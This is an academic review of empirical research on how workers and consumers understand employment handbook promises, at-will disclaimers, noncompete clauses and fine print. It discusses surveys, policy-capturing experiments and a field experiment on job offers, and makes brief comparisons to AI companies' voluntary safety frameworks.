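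The form had no question about why respondents chose their answers, so even these 25 may have reached the Missouri answer for a different reason. Some may have known that Missouri courts do not enforce handbooks. Others may have thought that saving money is a "just and sufficient cause" and that the company had therefore kept its promise.

The detail about several years of service could also matter in court. In *Pugh v. See's Candies* (1981), a California court found an implied promise of job security in the whole employment relationship, including the employee's length of service and the praise and assurances he had received. A few years of good work alone would probably not be enough, and most courts would treat a clear disclaimer as decisive. But a California worker who believed that long service gave her some job security would have had some legal support.

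Some courts let a jury decide what an ambiguous handbook means, and jurors come from the same population as the survey respondents. Estlund notes that employers may have reason to fear that jurors will readily find a promise of the fair treatment they already think workers are owed. A worker who misunderstands the legal rule could therefore still sometimes be right that a court would protect her.

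The survey also raises a problem for the theory behind the handbook cases, that the employer's words lead workers to expect job security, because most respondents expected it without them. Only the 60 who had thought the dismissal lawful could be persuaded otherwise by a promise, and 35 of them (about 10% of the whole sample) changed their minds after reading the just-cause promise. The manual can at most have confirmed what the other 277 already believed. If the legal test is whether a statement *caused* someone to rely on it, a survey has to show both that most readers believe they are protected and what they would have believed without the statement.

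### Disclaimers outside the survey

Respondents read the disclaimer in italics immediately before they answered a question about its effect. Workers usually see it in a handbook or on an application form, and by the time they lose their jobs they may have forgotten it, if they noticed it at all. Estlund therefore thinks the survey may exaggerate how much disclaimers teach people. Court cases show how inconspicuous real disclaimers can be. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld a two-sentence disclaimer in a 53-page manual without asking whether it was prominent. Alaska's highest court refused to enforce a one-sentence disclaimer in an 85-page manual, and Wyoming's rejected one printed in the same size and type as the text around it.

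Workers may also not see a disclaimer until after they accept a job. Only 51% of Kim's respondents remembered receiving a handbook or manual before they accepted their most recent job, and 43% remembered receiving a written description of the employer's policies on dismissal. Workers who received neither beforehand could not have used a disclaimer to compare job offers, however well they understood it. Those who did receive a handbook may not have read it.

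One proposal is to presume just cause so that employers have to announce at-will terms. These findings weaken that proposal, because most of the mistaken respondents kept their view after reading such an announcement. Estlund concludes that changing the default would achieve little if employers could escape it with a standard disclaimer. She prefers a right to just cause that workers can give up only if they understand what they are losing. Kim similarly suggests that courts could require employers to explain what just cause means and what a worker loses without it.

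The survey did not test whether a fuller explanation would succeed. Kim also acknowledges that the harder it is to contract out of a default rule, the closer that rule comes to being mandatory, and she does not think her study is enough to justify a mandatory just-cause rule on economic grounds.

Respondents saw each statement separately, which is the most serious limitation in applying the results to real documents. An employer's manual often contains both a promise and a disclaimer, sometimes many pages apart, and a safety framework can combine a commitment with a right to change it. We cannot predict from these results what people would believe after reading both in the same document.

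## Experiments that vary the handbook's wording and the employer's conduct

An experiment with job-offer letters comes closer to the mixture of promise and disclaimer in real documents. McKinney, Whitaker and Hindman (2012), in *Discharge Policy Information In The Job Offer Letter*, varied whether a letter implied a promise of job security and whether it stated that employment was at will, so a letter could contain either, both or neither. They measured how attractive recruits found the organization and what recruits thought it would owe them. Organizational psychologists use the term psychological contract for a person's beliefs about what employer and worker owe each other, whether or not a court would enforce them.

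The disclaimer lowered both what recruits thought the organization owed them and how attractive they found it, even when the letter also implied a promise. The promise on its own made the organization more attractive but had no detectable effect on what recruits thought it owed them. Recruits may have already assumed that an employer should fire people only for a good reason, in which case the promise would not have changed their view. Or the promise may have been too weakly implied to count as one.

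This loss of appeal to recruits matters for the proposal to presume just cause unless the employer announces at-will terms. Kim's results suggested that most workers would still misunderstand the law after such an announcement. The offer-letter results suggest that recruits would nevertheless think less of an employer that made it, which would give employers a reason to offer just cause instead. But that reason would be weak if every employer made the same announcement, as nearly all handbooks now do, because recruits would have no better offer to turn to.

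### How policy capturing works

Schmedemann and Parks, whose 1994 survey also tested legal knowledge, studied handbook promises with a method called policy capturing. People often cannot say what influenced their judgments, so the researcher has them rate many short scenarios that differ in a few details, then works out from the ratings how much each detail influenced them.

*Beyond Words* (Schmedemann 2003) gave every respondent the same opening story. A company has just dismissed an employee of several years for poor performance. A company document says that people dismissed for this reason may discuss the dismissal with management, hear the reasons and give their side, but this employee was not given that chance. Respondents then read twelve scenarios, each adding three sentences to the story. In one scenario, the company has nearly always let other dismissed employees have the discussion,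 co-workers have said that the company can ignore the document if it wants to, and the employee first read the document at the job interview.

After each scenario, respondents rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the employer had breached its legal contract, and that it had violated its moral obligation. They rated both statements twice, once assuming the document was a handbook at a company without a union and once assuming it was a labor agreement. These ratings alone came to 48 per person.

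The twelve scenarios combine two versions of the company's past conduct, two of the co-workers' opinion and three of when the employee first read the document. In half of the scenarios the company nearly always kept its promise, and in the other half it never did. The other details are evenly balanced between the two halves, so the difference between their averages gives the effect of past conduct.

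Someone who reads twelve nearly identical stories soon notices what changes between them, and may give those changes more weight than she would in real life. The size of an effect also depends on how much the versions differ. A company that nearly always keeps its word is almost the opposite of one that never does, and a milder contrast would probably have had a smaller effect.

### Verbs, disclaimers and the look of a contract

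The 1994 experiment varied the text of the handbook. According to Schmedemann's later summary, the strength of the verb in the promise and the presence of a disclaimer most affected whether respondents thought there was a contract. Legal jargon, the specificity of the promise and a signature block had less influence. The summary does not give effect sizes.

Respondents therefore noticed how strong the verb was, at least when they could compare versions. They paid more attention to it than to features that merely make a document look like a contract.

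Courts have looked for similar things in handbooks, though they weigh them somewhat differently. In *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983), which Schmedemann describes, a bank gave an employee a handbook shortly after his probation ended and fired him about a year later over deficiencies in his loan files. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that a handbook can form a contract if its language is definite and not just a general statement of policy. One passage listed the steps from an oral reprimand to discharge and said that "in no instance" would the bank discharge anyone without a review by its executive officer. The court found this definite enough to bind the bank, but not a passage headed "Job Security," which said that employment in banking was very stable and that the bank had no seasonal layoffs.

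The bank's disciplinary passage was both firm and specific, so the case does not show which matters more. In the experiment, firmness mattered more than specificity. Readers may therefore give a firm but vague promise more weight than a Minnesota court would.

The respondents were the same business students and lawyers who answered the questions about legal knowledge. Kim doubted that those answers were typical, because the group was far more educated than most employees and was taking related coursework. Her objection also applies to their responses to the handbook's wording, because a class on employment contracts might well teach students what a disclaimer is for, and a typical worker might give it less weight.

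### What the company had done before

Schmedemann recruited 167 people for the 2003 experiment. The 89 graduate students in law and business played the employee, and the 23 human resource managers, who had no legal training, played the company's manager. Of the 55 lawyers, 32 represented the company and 23 represented the employee. The students had not yet studied the subject, which removes one of the problems with the earlier experiment. However, they were still very different from typical workers, and 92% of all participants were white.

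The table shows how strongly each group agreed that the employer had breached a legal contract when the document was a handbook.

| Scenarios | Students as employee | Managers | Employee's lawyers | Company's lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company nearly always kept the promise | 4.84 | 5.31 | 4.78 | 4.98 |
| Company never kept it | 4.36 | 4.47 | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Co-workers think the promise binds the company | 4.66 | 5.11 | 4.56 | 4.62 |
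| Co-workers think the company can ignore it | 4.54 | 4.68 | 4.28 | 4.44 |
| Employee read the document before being hired | 4.78 | 5.08 | 4.89 | 4.95 |
| Employee read it a year ago | 4.58 | 4.90 | 4.61 | 4.59 |
| Employee read it after the dismissal | 4.44 | 4.76 | 3.77 | 4.05 |

The company's past conduct made a statistically significant difference in all four groups, from about half a point among the students to nearly a full point among the company's lawyers. Schmedemann compares this to a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law, that gives great weight to how the parties have carried out an agreement. The rule normally concerns repeated dealings between the same two parties, in which one performs and the other has a chance to object. In the scenarios, however, the company had been dealing with other employees. Respondents may have taken its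 conduct as evidence of what the company thought its document meant, or thought that a company should treat all its employees alike.

Past conduct changed how strongly the students agreed, but their average stayed slightly above the neutral point of 4, at 4.36, even when the company had never kept its promise. A company that routinely ignores its own policy may therefore weaken the impression that the policy is binding without removing it. If an AI company follows a voluntary safety framework through several releases, that record may likewise lead readers to see the framework as more binding than its text makes it.

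Courts can also treat a written policy as only part of the evidence. Schmedemann cites *Shah v. American Synthetic Rubber Corp.* (1983), in which a company fired a chemical engineer after a little over a year. The Kentucky Supreme Court considered the circumstances as a whole and found enough evidence for his claim to go forward. Those circumstances included the company's sales pitches, the benefits he had given up at his old job, employees who had stayed for twenty years, and the personnel director's explanation of "for cause."

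The opinions of co-workers had much less influence. The difference was statistically significant only among the managers, and only for the handbook. Schmedemann suggests that people give little weight to the views of others who are bound by the same document and did not help write it. A small effect is still likely, because every comparison she reports goes in the same direction, across four groups, two types of document and both legal and moral judgments. Groups of 23 people are too small to detect such an effect reliably. But if real workers are like these respondents, a mistaken belief about a handbook will not spread easily just because colleagues repeat it.

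The lawyers cared much more than the students about when the employee had read the document. An employee who first sees a promise after losing her job cannot have relied on it. Among the employee's lawyers, agreement fell from 4.89 when she had read the document before being hired to 3.77 when she had read it only after the dismissal. The lower figure was the only group average in the experiment on the side of disagreement. The students' rating fell by only a third of a point, which was still statistically significant, and the managers showed no significant difference. The lay respondents' sense that the company had broken a contract mostly did not depend on whether the employee had known about the promise. Their view resembles the New Jersey court's in Woolley's case, which did not require a worker to prove that he had relied on the manual.

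### Legal and moral obligation

The type of document made the largest difference for the students. When the same promise appeared in a labor agreement instead of a handbook, their agreement that the employer had breached a contract rose by more than a point.

| Group | Handbook: legal breach | Handbook: moral breach | Labor agreement: legal breach | Labor agreement: moral breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
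| Students as employee | 4.60 | 5.38 | 5.70 | 5.54 |
| Managers | 4.90 | 5.86 | 5.93 | 5.82 |
| Employee's lawyers | 4.42 | 4.53 | 4.93 | 4.59 |
| Company's lawyers | 4.53 | 4.54 | 5.85 | 4.37 |

Respondents had good reason to make this distinction, since most labor agreements require just cause and arbitrators enforce them. But the questions about the handbook and the labor agreement came one after the other, which made the comparison hard to miss. Schmedemann acknowledges that this was a "rather obvious presentation," chosen partly to avoid tiring respondents. This format may have exaggerated the difference.

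The students and managers thought a company that broke a handbook promise had done something morally wrong, but they were less sure that it had broken a contract. The students' moral ratings were 0.78 points higher than their legal ratings, and the managers' were 0.96 points higher. When the promise was in a labor agreement, the gap nearly disappeared, because the legal ratings rose and the moral ones hardly changed. Schmedemann suggests that people have an idea of the right balance between a worker's security and a manager's freedom, and that they think the law gives workers without a union less security than that balance requires. She sees the same pattern in all four groups, but it barely appears in the lawyers' ratings, and the gap for the company's lawyers was 0.01 points with a handbook.

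She also suggests that lawyers may be less inclined to see a dispute in moral terms because their work requires them to weigh both sides' interests. The managers, who gave the highest moral ratings when the document was a handbook, were judging a promise that people in their job would normally have to carry out. Their strictness probably did not come from a wish to protect the company.

These results bear on the concern that workers in Kim's survey may have reported what they wished the law was. Her form asked only whether each dismissal was lawful, so respondents who thought it unfair had nowhere else to say so. Schmedemann asked about law and morality separately, and her educated respondents gave different answers, which shows that they could tell the two apart. Some of Kim's respondents might have given different legal answers if the form had let them record a moral objection first.

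### Telling employees the law

A disclaimer is an employer's claim about its own rights, and workers may not believe it. DiMatteo, Bird and Colquitt (2011), in *Justice, Employment, and the Psychological Contract*, studied the effect of information about the law itself. Each participant read one of twelve accounts of a dismissal, which differed in how fair the reason and procedure were. Some accounts also included varying amounts of information about dismissal law. The researchers then asked participants about their attitudes toward the company and their willingness to take legal action.

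DiMatteo and colleagues found that, among their 763 participants, those who had received significant information about the law beforehand were less inclined to sue or retaliate. A fair reason and a fair procedure each improved attitudes toward the company, and having both improved them considerably more.

This gives some support to Kim's suggestion that employers should have to explain the legal position, not just state that they may fire people for any reason. The support is indirect, because a person who decides not to sue may now think the dismissal was lawful, or may still feel wronged but expect to lose. Participants were also less inclined to retaliate, which suggests that expecting to lose was not the whole explanation, since the at-will rule doesn't make retaliation any less satisfying. Some participants may have come to think that the company had acted within its rights.

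Participants were also describing what they would do after an imaginary dismissal, and people who have lost their jobs might behave differently. Fewer lawsuits would save employers money, but the effect on workers depends on which claims they drop. An explanation that stressed the employer's freedom and hurried over the exceptions could discourage someone with a good discrimination claim from suing.

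### Why disclaimers seem stronger in these experiments than in Kim's surveys

In the 1994 experiment, a disclaimer was one of the two strongest influences on whether people thought a contract existed, and in the offer letters it outweighed a promise. Yet in Kim's survey, 74% of people who had wrongly called a dismissal unlawful kept that answer after reading a disclaimer. These results conflict less than they seem to.

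The results differ partly because the researchers reported different things. Schmedemann and Parks compared features of a document to see which had the most influence, while Kim counted how many people were still wrong. If Kim had only ranked her disclaimer and three promises by their overall effect, the disclaimer would have come first by a wide margin, even though most respondents were still wrong.

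The answer format also matters, because a seven-point scale can record small doubts that Kim's two possible answers could not. In the 2003 experiment, the company's past conduct clearly affected the students' ratings, but their average stayed on the side of agreement in both conditions. A yes-or-no question might have recorded few changes of mind.

Repeated comparison probably made the disclaimer more noticeable in the 1994 experiment, because policy capturing draws attention to whatever varies. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kim's respondents also judged the same dismissal with and without a disclaimer, though only once and with other questions in between.

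The samples also differed. Business students and lawyers are more likely than most people to know why companies write disclaimers. But education made only a modest difference in Kim's survey, so a more educated sample would probably have reduced the error without eliminating it.

The most important difference between these studies is probably the question each asked. Schmedemann asked whether the employer had breached a contract, McKinney and colleagues asked what the organization owed its recruits, and Kim asked whether a dismissal was lawful. A worker who understood the disclaimer but was mistaken about the law would rate the contract as weaker after reading the disclaimer, but would still give Kim the same answer.

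The 2003 experiment offers some evidence for this explanation. Before or after the scenarios, Schmedemann asked respondents what the law requires without a contract. For a workplace without a union, the two groups of lawyers agreed that an employer may fire someone without giving her an opportunity to know or refute its reasons, with averages of 5.16 and 5.30. The students disagreed, with an average of 2.66. Despite this very different view of the law, the students judged whether breaking the handbook promise had breached a contract much as the lawyers did, with an average of 4.60 compared with the lawyers' 4.42 and 4.53.

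Schmedemann draws a somewhat different conclusion, that respondents mostly looked to the contract and not the law for this kind of protection. Other answers support her conclusion. The students disagreed that an employer must consider the employee's explanation before firing her (2.78) or get a senior manager's agreement (2.87), and they were close to neutral on whether it must explain its reasons (4.30). A statute in Minnesota, where she ran the study, gives some support to a right to an explanation. The students seem to have had a general sense that the law protects workers, without believing in most of the specific rights this might involve.

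The studies also tested different rights. Schmedemann asked about the chance to discuss a dismissal for poor performance, a reason that most of Kim's respondents thought lawful. Kim tested her disclaimer on the firing of a satisfactory worker to save money, which most people thought unlawful before they read any document. A promise or a disclaimer can change opinions much more easily when it concerns a procedure that people do not expect the law to guarantee than when they think the law has already settled the matter.

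To test this explanation directly, researchers could show people Kim's disclaimer and the dismissal of the satisfactory worker, then ask whether the company had broken a contract and whether the dismissal was lawful. If the disclaimer made far fewer people say the company had broken a contract, but most still called the dismissal unlawful, their mistake would be mainly about the law. If both answers changed together, the differences in samples and methods would be the better explanation.

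## Studies of workers under real contracts

Survey questions show people an employer's terms and ask them to consider those terms, but someone starting a real job may never receive the terms or may have no reason to read them. Kim touched on this by asking respondents what they had learned about their last employer before accepting the job. Many remembered receiving a handbook or a written dismissal policy. In addition, 37.6% said the employer had told them its policy orally, 14.3% had heard about it from someone else, and 32.2% had heard whether the employer treated people fairly. Only 22.6% answered no to all five questions.

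Most respondents therefore had some information, but Kim did not ask what it was or check whether it was accurate. A handbook might promise just cause, disclaim it or not mention dismissal, and an interviewer might have sounded more reassuring than the handbook. Kim also doubts that workers could make good use of what they received, since someone who thinks the law already protects her has little reason to study the company's policy on firing.

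For his 1995 survey, J. Hoult Verkerke collected figures on at-will and just-cause terms through telephone interviews with employers in Virginia, California, Texas, Michigan and New York. The interviewers asked what documents the company gave its employees and what these said about dismissal. According to Kim, the employers apparently classified the statements themselves.

Verkerke acknowledged that his data "do not reveal the knowledge and beliefs of individual employees." The third of employers that specified no terms gave workers no statement to misread, so any mistake those workers made would have been about the law. His interview notes suggest that many employers were confused too, and he called a significant proportion of them "woefully ignorant" of the legal consequences of their own practices. A worker who asked her manager what the handbook meant could easily have received a wrong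 answer.

### Job seekers who notice an at-will statement

Wayland, Clay and Payne (1993), in *Employment‐at‐Will Statements*, surveyed job seekers about at-will statements in the application process. Respondents preferred organizations that did not use the statements, which they associated with greater risk, higher expectations of employees and a lack of concern for staff. They said these impressions would significantly influence their view of the employer. McKinney and colleagues likewise found in their offer-letter experiment that a disclaimer made an organization less attractive.

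Neither result shows that job seekers understood the law. An applicant can take an at-will statement as a sign of a harsh employer and still believe a court would protect her from unfair dismissal. Because the survey asked people directly about the statements, it also does not show how many applicants would notice one on a real form or turn down a job because of it. Researchers have studied both questions for a different employment term.

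### Beliefs about noncompete clauses

A noncompete clause bars workers from joining a competitor, usually for some period after they leave the job. Noncompetes are a useful comparison because only some states enforce them and because studies of them have much larger samples than Kim's. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force*, surveyed 11,505 people and found that about 18% currently had a noncompete and 38% had agreed to at least one in the past. Only 10% of employees had negotiated over theirs.

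Employers also use noncompetes where they have no legal force. *Understanding Noncompetition Agreements* (Prescott, Bishara and Starr, 2016) found that workers in California, which prohibits noncompetes, appeared just as likely to have one as workers in Florida, which is much more likely to enforce them.

*Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees generally think noncompetes, including their own, are enforceable even when they clearly are not. A review on Jotwell, a website about new legal scholarship, reports that about 75% of workers in states that enforce noncompetes thought they were enforceable, as did about 70% in states that do not enforce them. Kim's earlier comparison of three states also found that workers' beliefs about dismissal varied little with local law.

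Workers overestimate their protection against dismissal, but in states that do not enforce noncompetes, they underestimate their freedom to change jobs. Verkerke had suggested that workers might underestimate their legal rights, pointing out that few people who think they have suffered discrimination ever sue. Kim replied that the cost of a lawsuit could explain this even if workers understood the law, and her own results contradicted his suggestion. His suggestion fits noncompetes much better.

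Noncompetes also complicate Estlund's explanation of why disclaimers fail to persuade workers. She suggested that workers discount disclaimers because employers claim more in them than the law allows. Employers also do this in unenforceable noncompetes, yet most workers believe those terms are binding. Perhaps workers discount an employer's claim only when they already hold a contrary belief, as most do about dismissal. Or they may apply everyday morality in both cases, since firing someone for no reason seems wrong and so does breaking a signed agreement. The second explanation would extend Kim's argument that workers mistake a norm for a legal rule, though none of these studies tests it.

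The belief seems to affect what workers do. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) found that people with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were more likely to avoid competitors when they did, both in states that enforce the clauses and in states that do not. This is a correlation, because employers choose which workers to ask for a noncompete, and those workers may differ in ways that also affect how often they move. In a review for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Starr nevertheless treats such effects as a reason to question whether it is enough to leave enforcement to the states.

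### A field experiment on noticing a clause

Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, avoided the problem of selection by assigning noncompetes at random. In 2023 they worked with an investment company, which they call Firm A, to send about 14,000 real job offers to freelance recruiters. The first task was to review eight résumés, with pay capped at one hour. Every recruiter received a contract with a confidentiality clause, but the contract came in three versions:

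- one had no noncompete
- one had a noncompete on page seven of eight, which is where such clauses usually appear
- one had the noncompete on page one, with a separate signature, and the email offering the job also mentioned it

For six months after the work ended, the clause barred recruiters from competing with Firm A anywhere in the United States in fields that included finance, technology and healthcare. The researchers also varied the pay, offering either $25 or $60 an hour.

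Their model separates two things a worker may not know when she decides whether to take a job. Let *p* be how likely she thinks it is that the contract contains a noncompete, *q* how likely she thinks it is that a noncompete would stop her from moving, and *k* the amount she would lose if it did. The expected cost of the clause to her is *p* × *q* × *k*. Suppose she would lose $1,000, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the contract contains a noncompete and a 50% chance that a noncompete would be effective. Her expected cost is $100, but if the contract does contain an effective noncompete, she loses the full $1,000.

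A worker who misjudges *p* is mistaken about the text, while one who misjudges *q* may be mistaken about the law or about whether the employer would bother to threaten or sue. Moving the clause to page one corrects the estimate of *p* but not of *q*, so a worker who knowingly signs can still regret it. Similarly, an AI company that moved its right to amend a safety framework to the first page would help readers who had missed it, but not those who think a regulator would enforce the original version anyway.

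The recruiters spent a median of about two seconds on page seven, whether or not it contained a noncompete, and 33% of those who opened the contract skipped the page by using a button that took them straight to the signature. When the clause was on page one, nobody spent less than six seconds on that page.

The table shows what the recruiters did, as a share of everyone who received an offer. The last two columns give the percentage-point change from the contract without a noncompete, and an asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

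| Outcome | No noncompete | Clause on page seven | Clause on page one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the contract | 23% | −1.4 | −7.9* |
| Signed it | 15% | −1.6 | −2.3* |
| Completed the task | 12% | −1.1 | −1.8* |
| Joined a competitor before the reminder | 9% | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Joined a competitor after the reminder | 5% | −2.6* | −1.8* |

With the prominent clause, about 15% fewer recruiters completed the task, roughly the effect of cutting the pay by $12 an hour. This is better evidence than a stated preference because people were turning down real work. The clause on page seven had no clear effect on acceptance, probably because most recruiters never saw it. Among those who spent at least five seconds on the page, recruiters whose contract contained the clause were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign. That comparison is less reliable, since noticing a noncompete could make recruiters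 stay on the page longer.

These results are hard to reconcile with Epstein's assumption that people know the terms they accept. Most of those who signed the contract with the clause on page seven had not read it, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether they thought it a fair exchange. Higher pay also did not make recruiters more willing to accept a contract with a noncompete relative to one without. But Firm A could not adjust its offers during the experiment, so the study does not rule out that employers elsewhere pay more to fill jobs that require a noncompete.

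### What happened after a reminder

Recruiters who had worked for Firm A received an offer from a competitor, Firm B, about four weeks after finishing the task, on average. Cowgill and colleagues found that at first neither version of the noncompete had a detectable effect on who accepted, not even the prominent one, which recruiters had signed separately on page one. Recruiters may have forgotten the clause or doubted that Firm A would enforce it.

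About four weeks after Firm B's offers, Firm A reminded its former recruiters of their obligations, and Firm B then repeated its interest in hiring them. After that, being offered a noncompete reduced moves to Firm B by 36% when the clause was on page one and by 52% when it was on page seven. Among recruiters who had worked for Firm A, 39% of those without a noncompete had a contract with Firm B after the reminder. Signing a noncompete lowered that share by an estimated 12 percentage points when the clause was on page one and 20 points when it was on page seven.

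The recruiters who skipped page seven provide the most direct test of how people respond to discovering a term they had missed. Some had signed a noncompete on that page and others had not. Before the reminder, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they joined Firm B. After it, the share who joined was about 12 percentage points lower among those with a noncompete. The comparison included only 314 people, so the estimate is uncertain, but it agrees with the larger sample.

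Correcting a mistake about the text can therefore change behavior, but the timing matters. Recruiters who learned of the clause from the job offer could refuse the job, while those who learned of it from the reminder had already signed and could only choose whether to give up other work. Signing the clause on page seven reduced recruiters' earnings from the two firms by about 6% on average, and by 14% among those who had skipped the page.

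Besides informing people of the text, the reminder suggested that Firm A still cared about the clause and might enforce it, which would raise *q* as well as *p*. This may be why it affected even recruiters who had seen the clause on page one. The effect on that group was smaller, perhaps because people who knowingly accept a noncompete are those who least expect the employer to enforce it. They had also known about the clause for longer, so the reminder would have surprised them less.

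Experts who forecast the results expected a prominent noncompete to deter more recruiters from working for Firm A than it did. They also expected it to deter recruiters from joining Firm B before the reminder, but it had no detectable effect at that stage. Even experts can overestimate how much a visible term will influence people.

The effects were similar whether or not a recruiter's home state enforced noncompetes, which is some evidence that people obey clauses with no legal force. That evidence is limited because the contract said that Florida law applied, and a recruiter in California who read this might reasonably have been unsure which state's law governed. Prescott and Starr provide stronger evidence of mistakes about the law because they asked people directly what they believed.

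Freelance recruiters handle employment contracts professionally and depend on working for several companies, so they should have had more reason than most people to look for a noncompete. On the other hand, Firm A promised only one hour of work, and people may read more carefully before taking a permanent job. Even so, Cowgill and colleagues report survey evidence that roughly a third of workers with a noncompete say they did not read it or read it only quickly.

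### Telling workers the law

Firm A's reminder repeated the employer's terms but gave no information about whether a court would enforce them. Prescott and Starr tested the effect of such information by telling employees whether their own noncompete was enforceable. This changed both what employees believed and what they said they would do. But an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect their decision whether to take a new job.

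This may be because workers don't trust the information, or because they fear the cost of a lawsuit they would eventually win. Prescott and Starr found that people who thought an unenforceable noncompete was enforceable also thought their employer more likely to sue, but correcting that belief might not remove all fear of being sued. Some workers may also feel morally bound by what they signed. In Schmedemann's 2003 experiment, the graduate students and human resource managers were more certain that breaking a handbook promise was wrong than that it was a breach of contract, and workers may judge their own promises the same way.

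Workers who know the law may therefore still not feel free to act on it. The last stage of the field experiment came closer to removing all of these concerns. Firm A released randomly chosen recruiters from their noncompetes early, and they were 20% more likely to apply for a job with a competitor than recruiters not yet released. Unlike an explanation of the law, a release removes both the threat of a lawsuit and any moral obligation to the employer. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because Prescott and Starr asked workers about their plans, while Cowgill and colleagues recorded job applications.

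Prescott and Starr also found evidence that workers' beliefs stay inaccurate partly because workers are given too little information and partly because they seek too little. Employers have little reason to explain the law when they benefit from an unenforceable clause, and workers who think they already know the law see little need to check. The same is probably true of at-will employment. An employer must state its right to fire workers to get the protection of a disclaimer, but it gains nothing by making sure they believe it.

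Accurate information may also be less useful to an at-will worker. Someone who learns that her noncompete is unenforceable can accept a better job that she would otherwise have refused, but an at-will worker who learns that her employer can fire her without a reason may find that nearly every other employer offers the same terms. She could still save more money, look for a union job or be more cautious about giving up a secure position, but none of these studies followed workers to see whether learning the at-will rule led them to do so.

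## Experiments on how consumers read fine print

Most workers in Kim's survey who thought a dismissal was unlawful still thought so after reading a disclaimer. In experiments on loans, phone plans and other purchases, consumers often made the opposite mistake, expecting courts to enforce the paperwork as written even when the buyer had not read it and the seller had lied about what it said.

### Signatures and the feeling of having a contract

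Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2015), in *The Common Sense of Contract Formation*, gave 100 online participants several stories about a deal and asked when the American legal system would first find an enforceable contract. Each correct answer earned an extra 25 cents. In one story, a woman advertises her car on Facebook for $2,000. A friend emails her offering to pay that price, she emails back to accept, and he brings a check the next day. Participants read that people could form a contract by email, so her reply completed it. Wilkinson-Ryan (2015), in *Intuitive Formalism in Contract*, reports that 24% chose her reply, while 51% thought there was no contract until the friend paid.

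In another story, a homeowner signs a builder's offer alone at night and phones the next morning to accept. Legally, the phone call makes the contract. A third of the participants said so, but most said the signature did. Wilkinson-Ryan suggests that people learn contract law from the contracts they see most often, such as forms from Amazon and Visa. Customers sign these or click "I agree," hardly ever read or negotiate the terms, and are nearly always bound by them.

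A signature can also change behavior when it has no legal effect. Wilkinson-Ryan asked people to imagine they had agreed to sell a boat for $12,000, with a three-day waiting period in which either side could cancel without penalty. A second buyer then offered $12,500. Of those with only a verbal agreement, 44.0% would have cancelled the first sale, compared with 30.3% of those who had signed an agreement. The difference was barely statistically significant. The two groups did not differ in how wrong they thought cancelling would be.

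Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman found a similar effect with car insurance. All participants could cancel for free within three days, but they were less willing to shop around during that time if their contract had already begun than if it would begin when the three days ended.

But people can feel some commitment well before they sign. In one scenario, participants were buying a used car that they could return for a full refund. When they had only left the dealer a message, 88% were willing to drop the deal or were unsure. That share fell to 61% once the dealer had accepted their offer and to 43% once they had signed and paid. Participants also seemed to care whether a private seller had gone to trouble for them. If he had taken down his "For Sale" sign and had the car cleaned after they called, 70% would have switched to save $300, compared with 84% if he had cleaned it before advertising. That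 difference was not quite significant, but a second measure, the price at which they would switch, pointed in the same direction.

Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman conclude that people associate legal obligation with formalities, and moral obligation with promises and the other side's conduct. But participants were deciding whether to keep their own word, so the experiments do not show what the participants would have expected a court to require of a company.

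### Fine print that contradicts the seller

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, studied contracts that contradict what the seller said. In one story, a car dealer tells a buyer, William, that a payment plan has no fees and shows him a flyer for "Frank's No Fee Financing." William signs without reading the contract, which charges him $2.99 per payment, or several hundred dollars over five years.

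Of 57 online participants without legal training, 84% agreed that a court would probably make William pay the fees, and 62% agreed that he had consented to them. Only 32% thought it fair to make him pay. Another group, 57 students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools, was just as doubtful that the fees were fair, but only 51% expected a court to enforce them.

The lay participants were probably too pessimistic, though it is hard to say by how much. A buyer can generally escape a contract that a seller obtained by fraud, and courts often refuse to let fine print block a fraud claim. But in a 2005 case, a loan officer described a five-year prepayment penalty as lasting two years, and a federal appeals court ruled against the borrowers because they could have read the mortgage. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers based one of their later stories on that case. William's case also divided the legally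 trained participants, half of whom expected him to lose.

The researchers tested whether the lie or the fine print mattered more by giving 151 people stories about a car loan, a phone plan and a mortgage. Some read versions with both a false statement and a term contradicting it, while others read versions with only one of the two. The first two rows of the table show average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, and the rest show how many people said they would take legal action.

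| | Fine print only | False statement and fine print | False statement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court would require payment | 5.81 | 6.12 | 3.55 |
| The buyer reasonably assumed there was no fee | 4.06 | 4.56 | 5.88 |
| Legal action: car loan | 13% | 6% | 42% |
| Legal action: phone plan | 10% | 32% | 58% |
| Legal action: mortgage | 2% | 8% | 29% |

The lie made the buyer's assumption seem more reasonable, but it made no significant difference to whether people thought a court would require payment. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers conclude that people care about the written terms and ignore how the seller obtained the signature. The phone plan is a partial exception. When a plan advertised as "unlimited" had a monthly limit, about a third of participants would have taken legal action, compared with a tenth of those who read about the same limit without the false advertising.

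People also tend to blame a buyer for not reading a contract, even when they think nobody would have read it. Wilkinson-Ryan describes an earlier experiment of hers in which participants read about a man who learns that his credit card contract charges a fee for online payments. Some participants read that the contract was two pages long and others that it was fifteen. The fifteen-page group overwhelmingly thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to read the contract, but more than 80% of each group still blamed the man.

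Fine print may therefore protect a company that misleads its customers, regardless of how a court would rule. In another experiment by Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 100 people wrote down what they would do about a surprise loan fee. When the contract mentioned the fee, 73% would simply have paid, compared with 15% when it did not. Far fewer would have gone to court (10% against 57%) or complained to the company (8% against 32%). The researchers add that fine print discourages people from warning others, but their figures give little support for this. When the contract mentioned the fee, 10% would have tried to damage the company's reputation, compared with 13% when it did not.

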